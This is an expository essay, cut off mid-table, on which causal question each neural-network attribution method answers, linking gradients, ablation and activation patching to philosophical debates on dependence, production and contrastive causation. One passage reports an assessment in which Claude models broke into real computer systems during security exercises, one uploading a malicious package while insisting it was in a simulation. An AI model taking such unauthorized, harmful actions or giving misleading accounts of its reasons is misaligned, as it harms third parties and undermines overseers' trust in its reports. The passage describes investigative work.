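# Which causal question does each attribution method answer about a model's behavior?

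## What does it mean to attribute a model's behavior to a cause?

Attributing a neural network's behavior means assigning responsibility for it to particular parts of the model's input, its internal components or its earlier reasoning, usually as scores. If a model rates a loan application as risky, one method might give the applicant's postcode 0.4 and the stated income 0.1, while another might score pieces of the network instead. Attribution is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Developers design the training procedure but do not choose what the model learns from it, so nobody can look up the reason for an output in a specification.

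Dozens of attribution methods have appeared over the last decade, and they often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the input features in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices inside the methods that users rarely see, such as what to compare the actual input with. They say people should expect this disagreement because different methods compute different quantities.

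### The model as a graph of computations

A language model takes in text and produces a score for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Software first splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

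The parts pass information to one another through the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream has a vector at every token position, a few hundred numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as the token's own vector. Each head and each MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is just the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, the raw scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

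*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates how components pass information through the residual stream with an induction head, a type of attention head that continues repeated phrases. Suppose "Aunt Sally" has already appeared in the text, and the word "Aunt" comes up again. The head matches it with the earlier "Aunt", picks up information about the word that followed, and adds that information to the stream at the current position, which raises the logit for "Sally".

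Since every component adds its output to one shared stream, a component in an early layer can directly affect one in a much later layer. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an arrow wherever the output of one can enter another. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Under the rules in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) for connecting components, the MLP in the third layer receives arrows from 36 heads and two earlier MLPs, and the final output receives arrows from every component in the model.

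The analyst chooses how finely to divide the graph. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs per model, but well over 200,000 nodes per model when they divide the MLPs into single neurons. A component is any part of the network that an analyst can measure or change, and its activation is the value it takes on a particular input.

Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that a neural network is a complete causal graph, which fully explains how any valid input turns into an output. An analyst with access to the weights can read every activation, overwrite any of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. If two analysts with this access still disagree about what caused an output, their disagreement can't be due only to parts of the model they couldn't observe.

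Analysts must also define the output they want to attribute, which they do with a metric, a single number that represents the behavior. For example, a prompt might say that John and Mary went to a shop together and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which a good model continues with "Mary". A common metric for this behavior is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that adds 3 to the logit of every name does not change this metric, even if the model would not have produced a name without that component.

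Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over most other metrics, largely because components add to the residual stream and therefore contribute roughly additively to the logits. Probability is a worse metric because it isn't additive in this way. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting logit. Accuracy is cruder still, since it can attribute the whole effect to whichever of many contributors happened to move the right answer into first place. However, the logit difference also rises when a change only lowers the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the model has run.

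The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric would change if that activation changed by a tiny amount.

### What can receive the credit

The most familiar candidate causes are parts of the input. For example, an analyst can ask which words of "The Colosseum is in" led the model to answer "Rome". An analyst can also ask which of the model's components, such as attention heads or MLPs, supplied that answer.

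More recently, researchers have also treated steps of written reasoning as causes. Many models now write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the text that follows. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the prompt and the model's output into units such as sentences. They delete one unit at a time, feed the shortened text back to the model, and record how the log probability of each later unit changes. They then use a linear regression to turn these changes into a score for every pair of earlier and later units. The later units stay as the model first wrote them, so each score describes how the earlier unit affects the probability of that exact text. Other researchers delete a step and let the model write a new continuation, to study the range of what it might have gone on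 to say.

Researchers can also score training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, group it with input features and components because researchers use the same techniques on all three: changing something and observing the result, computing gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. But attribution to training data concerns how the network came to be what it is, while attribution to inputs, components and reasoning steps takes the trained network as given. The most direct way to test whether a training example mattered is to retrain the model without it.

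### One small network, three answers

A network small enough to check by hand shows how methods can disagree when nothing is noisy or unknown. It has three components and one output:

y = min(a + b, 1) + c

The model's output is y = min(a + b, 1) + c, where a, b and c are components and c adds to the capped sum as components add to the residual stream. The clean run, whose behavior we want to explain, has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.5. The sum a + b is 2, which the cap reduces to 1, so y = 1.5. A contrast run on a different input has a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0.5, so y = 0.5.

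One way to measure how far a is responsible for the 1.5 is to change a slightly. Raising a from 1 to 1.01 takes the sum from 2 to 2.01, which is still far above the cap, so y does not change and its slope with respect to a is 0.

Another analyst removes a by setting it to zero. The sum is then 0 + 1 = 1, which is just enough to reach the cap, so y is still 1.5 and the loss is 0.

A colleague starts from the contrast run instead and copies in the clean value of a. The sum goes from 0 to 1 and y rises from 0.5 to 1.5. This gain of 1 is the entire difference between the two runs.

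The same operations on c give nearly the opposite results. Nudging c changes y by the same amount, a slope of 1. Setting c to zero lowers y from 1.5 to 1. Transplanting c has no effect in either direction, because c has the same value in both runs.

| Component | Slope of y under a small nudge (clean run) | Loss when set to zero (clean run) | Gain when its clean value goes into the contrast run |
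|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two columns suggest that c matters and a does not, while the last column suggests the reverse. Every entry is correct, because each column answers a different question. For a, the nudge tests whether y would respond to a slightly different a while b stays at 1. The removal tests whether y would have been lower without a, again with b in place. The transplant tests whether a could raise the contrast run to the clean result without b. The answers are no, no and yes, which are consistent. Philosophers of causation draw a related distinction between an effect's dependence on a cause and the cause's production of the effect. A case like this one, where either a or b would have been enough, is a standard way to show the difference.

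The capped part of the network has a precedent in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which describes a small network whose output stops responding once its two inputs add up to more than 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues present this as a failure of both perturbation and gradient methods. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input that the analyst chooses, so it can assign credit where the gradient is zero. "Failure" seems too strong, because zero is the right answer to whether either input was making a difference by itself, and it misleads only a reader who wanted to know something else.

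The same point is harder to demonstrate in large models. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so explanations can't be checked against them directly, and any disagreement can be blamed on error. Li and Subramani compared two fast methods for scoring components on the same examples and found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. For each task, they also collected the components that regularly scored highest. The two methods' sets for one task shared 23% of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either, whereas a single method's sets for two different tasks shared 56%. This isn't clear evidence that the methods answer different questions, because some of the gap may be approximation error. Both methods multiply the difference between two runs by a signal passed backwards through the network, but they compute that signal differently.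 The toy network shows only that some disagreement would remain even if the calculations were perfect. Similarly, according to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), disputes among researchers who work on training data are usually about which counterfactual they are studying and seldom about the quality of their estimates.

Sarpong and Commey argue that most methods for scoring input features, including all those that use gradients, compute associations relative to some reference, and that the scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This warning is sound when someone reads a score as a fact about the world, for instance that a higher income would make an applicant more likely to repay. It matters less for questions about the network itself, because an analyst can make the change and see what the network does.

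### Four families of method

Most methods that score the parts of a finished model belong to one of four families.

- Gradient methods measure the slope of the metric, either at the actual values or averaged along a path that leads to them.
- Decompositions split the output, or its difference from a baseline (the alternative value against which the analyst judges the actual one), into shares that add up to the whole.
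- Ablations replace a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from unrelated input, and record how the metric changes.
- Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with the value it took in another, as when an analyst copies activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and watches whether "Paris" gains on "Rome".

The nudge, the removal and the transplant are the simplest gradient, ablation and patching methods, respectively. A decomposition of the clean run's 1.5 would attribute 0.5 to c and the remaining 1 to a and b together, and the analyst would have to supply a rule for dividing that 1 between them.

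The choice among these questions matters to an auditor, a person or AI agent who investigates whether and why a model behaves in a worrying way. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing repeatedly that it was inside a simulation. Anthropic had at first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' own statements. To test whether the professed belief affected the action, investigators ran a separate experiment. They edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then ran the model onward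 from that point. The model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but it carried on at about the same rate until they added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet.

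## What is the difference between producing an effect and making a difference to it?

In the toy network y = min(a + b, 1) + c, setting a to zero did not change y, but copying a's clean value into the contrast run produced the entire difference between the two runs. Philosophers have argued over cases with this structure for about fifty years, mostly using stories about Suzy and Billy, two children who throw rocks at bottles. The stories distinguish two meanings of "cause": something without which the effect would not have happened, and something that brought the effect about.

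In *Causation*, David Lewis (1973) based a theory of causation on what would have happened without the cause. He was reacting to regularity theories, which treat a cause as one of a set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, are together enough for the effect. These theories have trouble distinguishing causes from events that regularly accompany the effect, such as a falling barometer, which comes before a storm but doesn't cause it.

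Lewis's alternative uses counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Roughly, "If A had been true, C would have been true" holds when, among the possible worlds where A is true, C is true in those most similar to the actual world. An event e depends causally on a separate event c if both happened and e would not have happened without c.

The counterfactuals must not reason from an effect back to its causes. One might reason that if the barometer had shown a different reading, the air pressure must have been different, and so perhaps there would have been no storm. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) blocks this reasoning by changing the world at the time of the supposed cause just enough to remove it, then letting the laws of nature run forward from there. Under this rule, changing the barometer's reading is like moving its needle by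 hand, which doesn't affect the weather.

Lewis considered dependence sufficient but not necessary for causation. He held that causation is transitive, meaning that a cause of an event's cause also causes that event, but dependence isn't always transitive. So he defined a cause as an event linked to its effect by a chain in which each event depends on the one before.

The chain helps when there is a backup. Suppose Billy will throw his rock only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. Suzy throws and the bottle shatters. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have broken it, so the shattering does not depend on her throw. But it does depend on her rock being halfway to the bottle, because by then Billy has decided not to throw, and if her rock vanished in mid-air the bottle would survive. The rock's position depends on her throw, which completes the chain. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the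 effect and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not. Philosophers call this case early preemption because Suzy cuts off the backup before the bottle breaks.

### When the bottle would have broken anyway

Now suppose both children throw, and Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's rock flies through the space where it stood. This is called late preemption. Lewis's chain of dependence doesn't connect Suzy's throw to the shattering, because if her rock vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still break the bottle. Yet people agree that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

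If the rocks land at the same instant, the shattering is overdetermined, meaning that two causes operate at once and each is sufficient for the effect. The shattering doesn't depend on either throw alone, but it does depend on there being at least one. Beckers and Vennekens write in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* that most people call both throws causes. Lewis had no clear intuition about such cases and was willing to let the best overall theory decide. Components a and b in the toy network are in the same position as the two rocks.

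Defining the effect more narrowly is an obvious repair for late preemption, but it counts too many things as causes. Without Suzy the bottle would have broken slightly later, so the exact shattering that occurred, including its timing, did depend on her. But many other things also affect exactly when and how something breaks. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, discusses a dog that barks in the distance as the children throw their rocks at a window. The bark makes the glass vibrate imperceptibly, so under the narrow definition it is also a cause of the breakage.

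Hall has a better objection, which came from the philosopher Steve Yablo. In this example, Billy has a "Smart Rock" with sensors and an engine. If Suzy's rock deviates at all, the Smart Rock is programmed to make the bottle shatter exactly how and when it actually does. Suzy's rock doesn't deviate, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her throw makes no difference even to the details of the shattering, but it still plainly seems to be the cause.

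McDonnell finds the dog example less troubling because the bark does contribute something, though not a difference anyone cares about, and Lewis had said he wanted to count every cause, not only the interesting ones. McDonnell therefore separates making a contribution from making a particular difference. When a firing squad of eight shoots a prisoner, each bullet contributes to the death, but only the squad as a whole, and no single shooter, makes the difference between the prisoner's living and dying. Which difference matters depends on what the questioner has in mind, and contrastive theories of causation build this dependence into every causal claim.

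### Double prevention

Hall's argument for two concepts of causation starts from what a defender of Lewis would need in order to get late preemption right. The chain already relies on transitivity. There are two further principles that would pick out Suzy's throw:

- Locality: a continuous series of intermediate events, in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on the character of the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on what else is going on nearby.

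A continuous path runs from Suzy's hand to the breaking glass, but not from Billy's. Her throw and its consequences are also just as they would be if Billy had stayed at home, and in that case the shattering would clearly depend on her throw. By intrinsicness, her throw is therefore a cause even when Billy is present.

Hall then describes a case in which all three principles conflict with dependence. Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter plane. Billy shoots down an approaching enemy pilot, and Suzy, who notices nothing, bombs her target. If Billy had not fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down and she would not have bombed the target. This is called double prevention because Billy's shot prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on the shot, so under Lewis's theory the shot is a cause of the bombing.

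But the fight may have taken place hundreds of miles from Suzy, with no physical process connecting it to her plane, so counting it as a cause violates locality. Some philosophers try to fill the gap with a series of absences, such as Enemy's failure to approach and to fire. Hall replies that these absences, if they are located anywhere, lie along the route Suzy would have flown if attacked, which may differ from her actual route.

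To test intrinsicness, Hall adds that Enemy was waiting for radio instructions and that his base would have told him to attack the nearest target. In a second version, the base would have told him to come home. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight are exactly the same in both versions, but in the second Enemy was no threat, so the bombing does not depend on the shot. The plans of people at a distant base, who never sent an order, therefore determine whether the bombing depends on the shot.

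Transitivity fails too. Enemy's alarm clock woke him that morning, and if it hadn't rung, he would not have been there for Billy to shoot. The shot depends on the alarm and the bombing depends on the shot, so by transitivity the alarm is a cause of the bombing. That is absurd, because the alarm only helped create a threat that Billy then removed.

A defender of Lewis therefore needs these principles to handle preemption but must give them up to handle double prevention. Hall responds that "cause" covers two relations. Dependence holds when the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Production holds when the cause brings about the effect through a connected process, and only production is transitive, local and intrinsic. Suzy's rock produces the shattering even when the shattering does not depend on it. Billy's shot makes a difference to the bombing without producing it. An omission,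 such as a neighbor's failure to water the plants, can be a cause only in the sense of dependence.

I find the case against a single relation with all these properties convincing, but it doesn't establish that there are exactly two.

 Hall concedes as much, and offers the division into two as a working hypothesis. According to Beckers and Vennekens, Hall later abandoned it.

### What a producing process is

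Dependence is easy to define, but "bringing about" is harder. Wesley Salmon proposed that a causal process is one that can carry a mark. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) explains the idea with a rotating projector that sweeps a spot of light across a distant wall. The spot looks like a moving object, but if someone puts a red filter in the beam at one point, the spot turns red there and is white again further on, because each position of the spot comes from the projector and has no influence on the next. A chalk mark on Suzy's rock, by contrast, would travel with the rock to the bottle.

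Some shadows wrongly pass this test. If a passenger holds a flag out of a car window, the car's shadow carries the flag's shadow along the wall. The definition also looks circular, since a mark is a change that a causal interaction introduces, and an interaction is causal if it introduces a mark. Salmon and Phil Dowe later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum. On this view, Suzy's throw causes the shattering because her rock carries momentum to the glass.

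But Billy's rock also pushes air and exerts a tiny gravitational pull, so it too passes something to the bottle. Kistler raises this problem for backup causes in general, because physical transmission is almost everywhere. We can use the transfer of a conserved quantity to show that two events are physically connected, but we need something else to show that the connection mattered to this effect.

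Hall analyzes production in terms of sets of earlier events, without mentioning energy. The events in such a set would have been enough for the effect by themselves, but not if any one of them were missing. When there is only one such set at each moment, its members are, with some refinements, the producers. When a backup complicates matters, Hall looks for a matching process in simpler surroundings, such as Suzy's throw on a day without Billy. Hall calls this proposal speculative and leaves open how close the match must be.

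### Interventions and the Halpern–Pearl test

Interventionism, which Judea Pearl developed mathematically and James Woodward philosophically, explains causation in terms of control. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) summarizes the view as the claim that X is a cause of Y if, in some situation, intervening to change X could change Y. Interventionists usually model a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. An intervention replaces the equation for X with a fixed value and leaves the others alone, so only variables downstream of X can change.

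The intervention need not be a human action; an injury that damages one brain region can also show what that region does. Kistler points out that it may be impossible to intervene on some causes. For example, it is doubtful that anything could move the moon without also affecting the tides directly. Kistler therefore treats interventions as strong evidence of causation but not as a complete account of what it is.

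Interventionism in this general form doesn't settle what broke a particular bottle, since both children's throws can break bottles. Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of an actual cause to answer that question. In its simpler, later version, the test runs as follows:

1. Check that the candidate cause and the effect both happened.
2. Choose some other variables, or none, and hold them at the values they actually had.
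3. Change the candidate cause and recalculate everything else. If the effect changes under at least one choice in step 2, the candidate is a cause.

A model of late preemption needs five variables: whether each child throws, whether each child's rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

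Both children actually throw, and only Suzy's rock hits the bottle. To test whether her throw is a cause, we cancel it while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit. Neither rock then hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we instead cancel Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

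Beckers and Vennekens object that the test of Suzy's throw relies on a strange situation in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock misses, although the story says it would have hit. A defender could reply that nobody is predicting a miss, and that holding the variable fixed just isolates Suzy's route to the bottle from Billy's. That reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain which variables an analyst may hold fixed or why anyone should care about the result.

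This test also handles overdetermination poorly. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same time and we hold Billy's throw at its actual value, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws. The same holds with the roles reversed, so only the pair of throws counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version avoids this by also allowing values that the variables did not actually have, such as Billy not throwing. It then needs technical restrictions on which values are allowed, and Beckers and Vennekens object that no clear principle supports these restrictions.

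### One concept, two, or a compromise

Some philosophers reply to Hall that only production is causation, and that people call omissions causes because they confuse causing something with explaining it or being to blame for it. Hall partly agrees that production is the more central notion, since people hesitate to call Billy's shot at Enemy a cause but don't hesitate with Suzy's rock. But making a difference is what matters for decisions. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench but probably lose if you play. Playing is clearly the wrong choice, even though it is your only chance to help produce a victory.

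Hall also describes a box that sends out a signal when it receives signals from both c and d, so c and d seem to produce its output together. Inside the box, though, the signal from d only suppresses a part that would have blocked the signal from c, so at this finer level d is a double preventer. Hall concludes that whether d is a producer depends on the level of description. This seems to be a problem for the view that only production is causation, because whether d is a cause at all would then depend on the level of description too.

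By contrast, Paul Henne argues in *One Concept of Causation*, from experiments on people's judgments, that there is only one concept of causation and that it is counterfactual. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes one underlying causal "stuff" that people discuss at a more concrete level and a more abstract one. This would make the world simpler than Hall's theory suggests, but speakers would still have to specify the level of each claim. Hall accepts either two concepts or two kinds of causation, as long as they need different analyses.

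Beckers and Vennekens try to combine the two relations in one definition: c caused e if c produced e, and the absence of c would not have produced e. They use "produce" more broadly than Hall, so that omissions can be steps in the process, and they use the timing of events to rule out Billy's late rock. They prove that e depends on c exactly when c produced e and the absence of c would have produced the absence of e. Their definition relaxes the second half of that condition. Suzy's throw can therefore be a cause even if the bottle would have broken without it, as long as her not throwing would not have produced the breaking.

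| Candidate cause | Dependence | Hall's production | Halpern–Pearl, later version | Beckers and Vennekens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, both rocks hit together | No | Yes | Only jointly with Billy's | Yes |
| Suzy's throw, her rock hits first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's throw, Suzy's rock hits first | No | No | No | No |
| Suzy's throw, Billy would throw only if she didn't, and could not miss | No | Yes | Yes | No |
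| Billy's shot at Enemy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Beckers and Vennekens defend the surprising "No" for Suzy in the fourth row by comparing her case with a railway switch. An engineer sends a train down the left track instead of the right, but the tracks rejoin, so the train would have arrived either way. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival, yet the equations are almost identical to those for Suzy and her backup. Beckers and Vennekens say people judge the cases differently because a boy with a rock might miss, while a railway track rarely fails. Once the model includes the possibility of a miss, Suzy's throw is a cause under their definition too.

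Clarke argues in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt* that no coherent theory can respect the typical person's intuitions about both preemption and switching. If Clarke is right, matching intuitions about more stories will not settle which definition is correct. Beckers now starts instead from the purpose of claims about actual causes, which he thinks is to communicate and learn the structure of a causal model. His newer definition cuts the connection from Billy's hit to the bottle and leaves open what happens if Suzy's rock doesn't arrive. The bottle might then survive, so her throw counts as a cause. With rocks and bombers, we can mostly only imagine such changes, but in a neural network an analyst can carry out every intervention these theories describe.

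## Why does a causal claim need a "rather than"?

To learn what an activation did, an analyst can overwrite it, but must choose another value to put in its place. Philosophers' counterfactuals involve the same choice. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, "if Suzy had not thrown her rock" could mean that she stood still, threw a feather or threw the rock a second later, and the bottle may survive in one case and not in another.

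Schaffer (2012), in *Causal Contextualism*, makes the alternative part of the causal claim. A complete claim has four places:

C rather than C* causes E rather than E*

C and E are the actual cause and effect, and C* and E* are alternatives that did not happen. Roughly, the claim is true if E* would have happened had C* happened. In the version Schaffer first published in 2005, C* and E* are sets that may contain several alternatives. On this view, "the switch caused the arrival" is incomplete in the same way as "Anna is taller".

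Suppose a railway switch has three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station and "express" brings it there fast. The switch is on "local" and the passengers arrive slowly. Did the setting cause them to arrive? Someone who feared the broken track will say yes. Someone who expected "express" will say no, because the passengers would have arrived anyway. Once both contrasts are explicit, the disagreement disappears:

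| The setting was... | ...and caused | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "local" rather than "broken" | a slow arrival rather than a derailment | Yes |
| "local" rather than "express" | a slow arrival rather than a fast one | Yes |
| "local" rather than "broken" | a slow arrival rather than a fast one | No, "broken" derails the train |
| "local" rather than "express" | a slow arrival rather than a derailment | No, "express" is safe too |

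All four rows describe the same switch setting and the same arrival, and changing either contrast is enough to change the answer.

The same ambiguity arises in genetics. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, describe guinea pigs with two copies of a coat-color gene, each either B or b. Animals with BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb causes an animal to be black, but having BB rather than Bb does not. If BB is contrasted with a set containing both Bb and bb, it is unclear whether having BB causes the black coat. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, accepts that such cases have no clear answer and holds that causation is well defined only when all the alternatives in the set would change the outcome or none of them would.

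Lawyers have a convention for choosing the contrast. If a boy drowns while a lifeguard naps, a court compares the nap with paying attention, not with wandering off to smoke. In Schaffer's account of the law, as Weber and De Bal explain it, courts contrast the cause with lawful conduct and the effect with a better outcome for the victim. Researchers who study neural networks have no convention this settled.

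### Facts and foils

Philosophers used contrasts to analyze explanation before they used them to analyze causation. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a why-question has a topic, the thing to be explained, and a contrast class, the alternatives to it. "Why did John kiss Mary?" might mean why he kissed her rather than waving goodnight, in which case his boldness is a good answer. It could also mean why he kissed Mary rather than Billy, which his boldness usually doesn't explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, this work inspired theories of causation that contrast the effect with alternatives. Christopher Hitchcock's theory contrasts the cause with alternatives, and Schaffer's does this for both cause and effect.

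Peter Lipton asked what makes a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" P is the fact and Q is the foil, the outcome that did not happen. In his example in *Making a Difference*, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India, rather than another country with the same drought, had a famine. The Indian government's failure to store food might explain the difference between the countries.

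Lipton's difference condition requires an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case of Q. David Lewis had proposed a weaker condition, which requires only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis once went to Monash University rather than to Oxford, and he explained this by citing Monash's invitation. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. It would still pass Lewis's test, though, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

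The condition resembles a controlled experiment. To learn why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, we look for something in Smith's medical history that is missing from Jones's. Lipton suggests that Jones is often a stand-in for Smith himself in a world where he stayed well, which we can't observe. An analyst can get closer to this ideal with a neural network by running it again on the same input with one activation changed. Comparing runs on different inputs is more like comparing Smith with Jones.

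Lipton leaves open which event on the foil's side "corresponds" to the cause, and what to do when there are several differences. The corresponding event is easier to identify in a network. If the two prompts line up, it is the activation of the same component in the other run. But there can still be several differences. In the toy network y = min(a + b, 1) + c, for example, both a and b differ between the clean run and the contrast run.

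### Can context fill in the contrast?

Many philosophers still think causation relates only two things, a cause and an effect. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, hold that one event causes another if at least one relevant change to the first would have made the second significantly different. On their view, if an assassin poisons someone's coffee and the victim dies, the poisoning caused the death, whatever contrast the speakers have in mind.

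Critics of contrastive accounts of causation say that contrasts affect what a speaker suggests, not whether the claim is true. "Torturing an innocent person *at noon* is immoral" sounds wrong because the emphasis suggests that other times would be fine, but the sentence is true. They say the same of "Socrates's drinking the hemlock *at noon* caused his death." They also doubt that there is a principled way to fill in the contrasts. Schaffer takes "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve awkwardly" to mean awkwardly rather than gracefully. By the same pattern, "the poisoning caused a painful death" should mean painful rather than painless. The claim would then be false, because without the poison the victim would have lived rather than died painlessly, but it seems true.

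Schaffer argues that the problem sentences seem false, not just irrelevant. If a madman keeps repeating that the earth is round, his remark is irrelevant, but nobody denies it. Forest rangers do deny that oxygen caused a fire, though visitors from Venus might name oxygen as the cause. Montminy and Russo reply that a true sentence can sound false when it takes something false for granted, as in "Homer does not know that the earth is flat". Schaffer admits he can't yet explain how context supplies two separate contrasts.

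This argument about language seems unresolved, but an experimenter needs the contrasts either way. Under Montminy and Russo's definition, something is a cause if *some* relevant change to it would alter the effect. Almost any component of a network has some replacement value that would alter the output, so without a limit on which changes are relevant, nearly every component would count as a cause. Montminy and Russo set that limit partly by norms about what is usual or proper, and nobody has agreed on such norms for the output of an attention head.

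Leaving the contrast to context also invites misunderstanding. The bank robber Willie Sutton said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out the foil in such questions. They gave 200 people 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The person could be asking why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

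One group of participants chose the foil, meaning the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations beforehand. So people seem to infer the foil by considering what else could have happened once they know the outcome.

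Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5. The models' choices also did not follow reliably from their own judgments about what could have happened. Newer models may do better, but the advice to state the foil when asking a chatbot a why-question takes almost no effort to follow.

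### The four places in an attribution experiment

Schaffer's four places correspond to four things in an attribution experiment. Component c in the toy network is an example:

| Place | In an experiment | Setting c to zero |
|---|---|---|
| C | the component's actual activation | c = 0.5 |
| C* | the baseline | c = 0 |
| E | the actual output | y = 1.5 |
| E* | the foil | y = 1 |

The claim in the last column is true: c's being 0.5 rather than 0 caused y to be 1.5 rather than 1. But c did not cause y to be 1.5 rather than 0.5, the output of the contrast run. c was also 0.5 in that run, so using it as the baseline gives no alternative value of c. This is like the case where both universities invited Lewis.

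Component a shows that the four places are not quite enough. Removing a and transplanting it both compare a = 1 with a = 0, but they gave different results because b was 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Schaffer is open to adding contrasts for events other than the cause and the effect, and an experimenter should at least report the other components' values.

Some methods require the analyst to choose the cause-side contrast. Ablation and activation patching need a replacement value. DeepLIFT needs a reference input, and so does integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from the reference to the actual input. Other methods have a built-in contrast, which applies even if the analyst never chooses a baseline. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, point out that gradient × input, which multiplies each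 input's value by its slope, implicitly compares the input with zero. So does the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares and passes them backwards through the network.

Koenen and Wright trained a network on simulated data in which one feature had an average of 2 and added its own value to the output. When this feature is 2, it contributes 2 against a baseline of zero and nothing against a baseline of the average. The plain gradient is about 1 whichever baseline is used, because it measures only how fast the output would change as the feature changes. Koenen and Wright, like Sarpong and Commey, attribute much of the disagreement between methods to differences like these.

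### One token or two

The effect-side contrast comes from the metric, so it can go unstated with any of these methods. If the metric is the logit of "Mary", a component's score measures how much higher that logit is than it would have been under the baseline, but not how the logits of other tokens differ. Adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary would leave all the probabilities the same, so a component can raise the logit of "Mary" without making the model any more likely to produce "Mary".

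Consider again the prompt about John and Mary that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". Suppose three heads affect the logits as follows:

| What the head does | Logit of "Mary" | "Mary" minus "John" | "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 to both names | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Subtracts 2 from "John" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to "Mary" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

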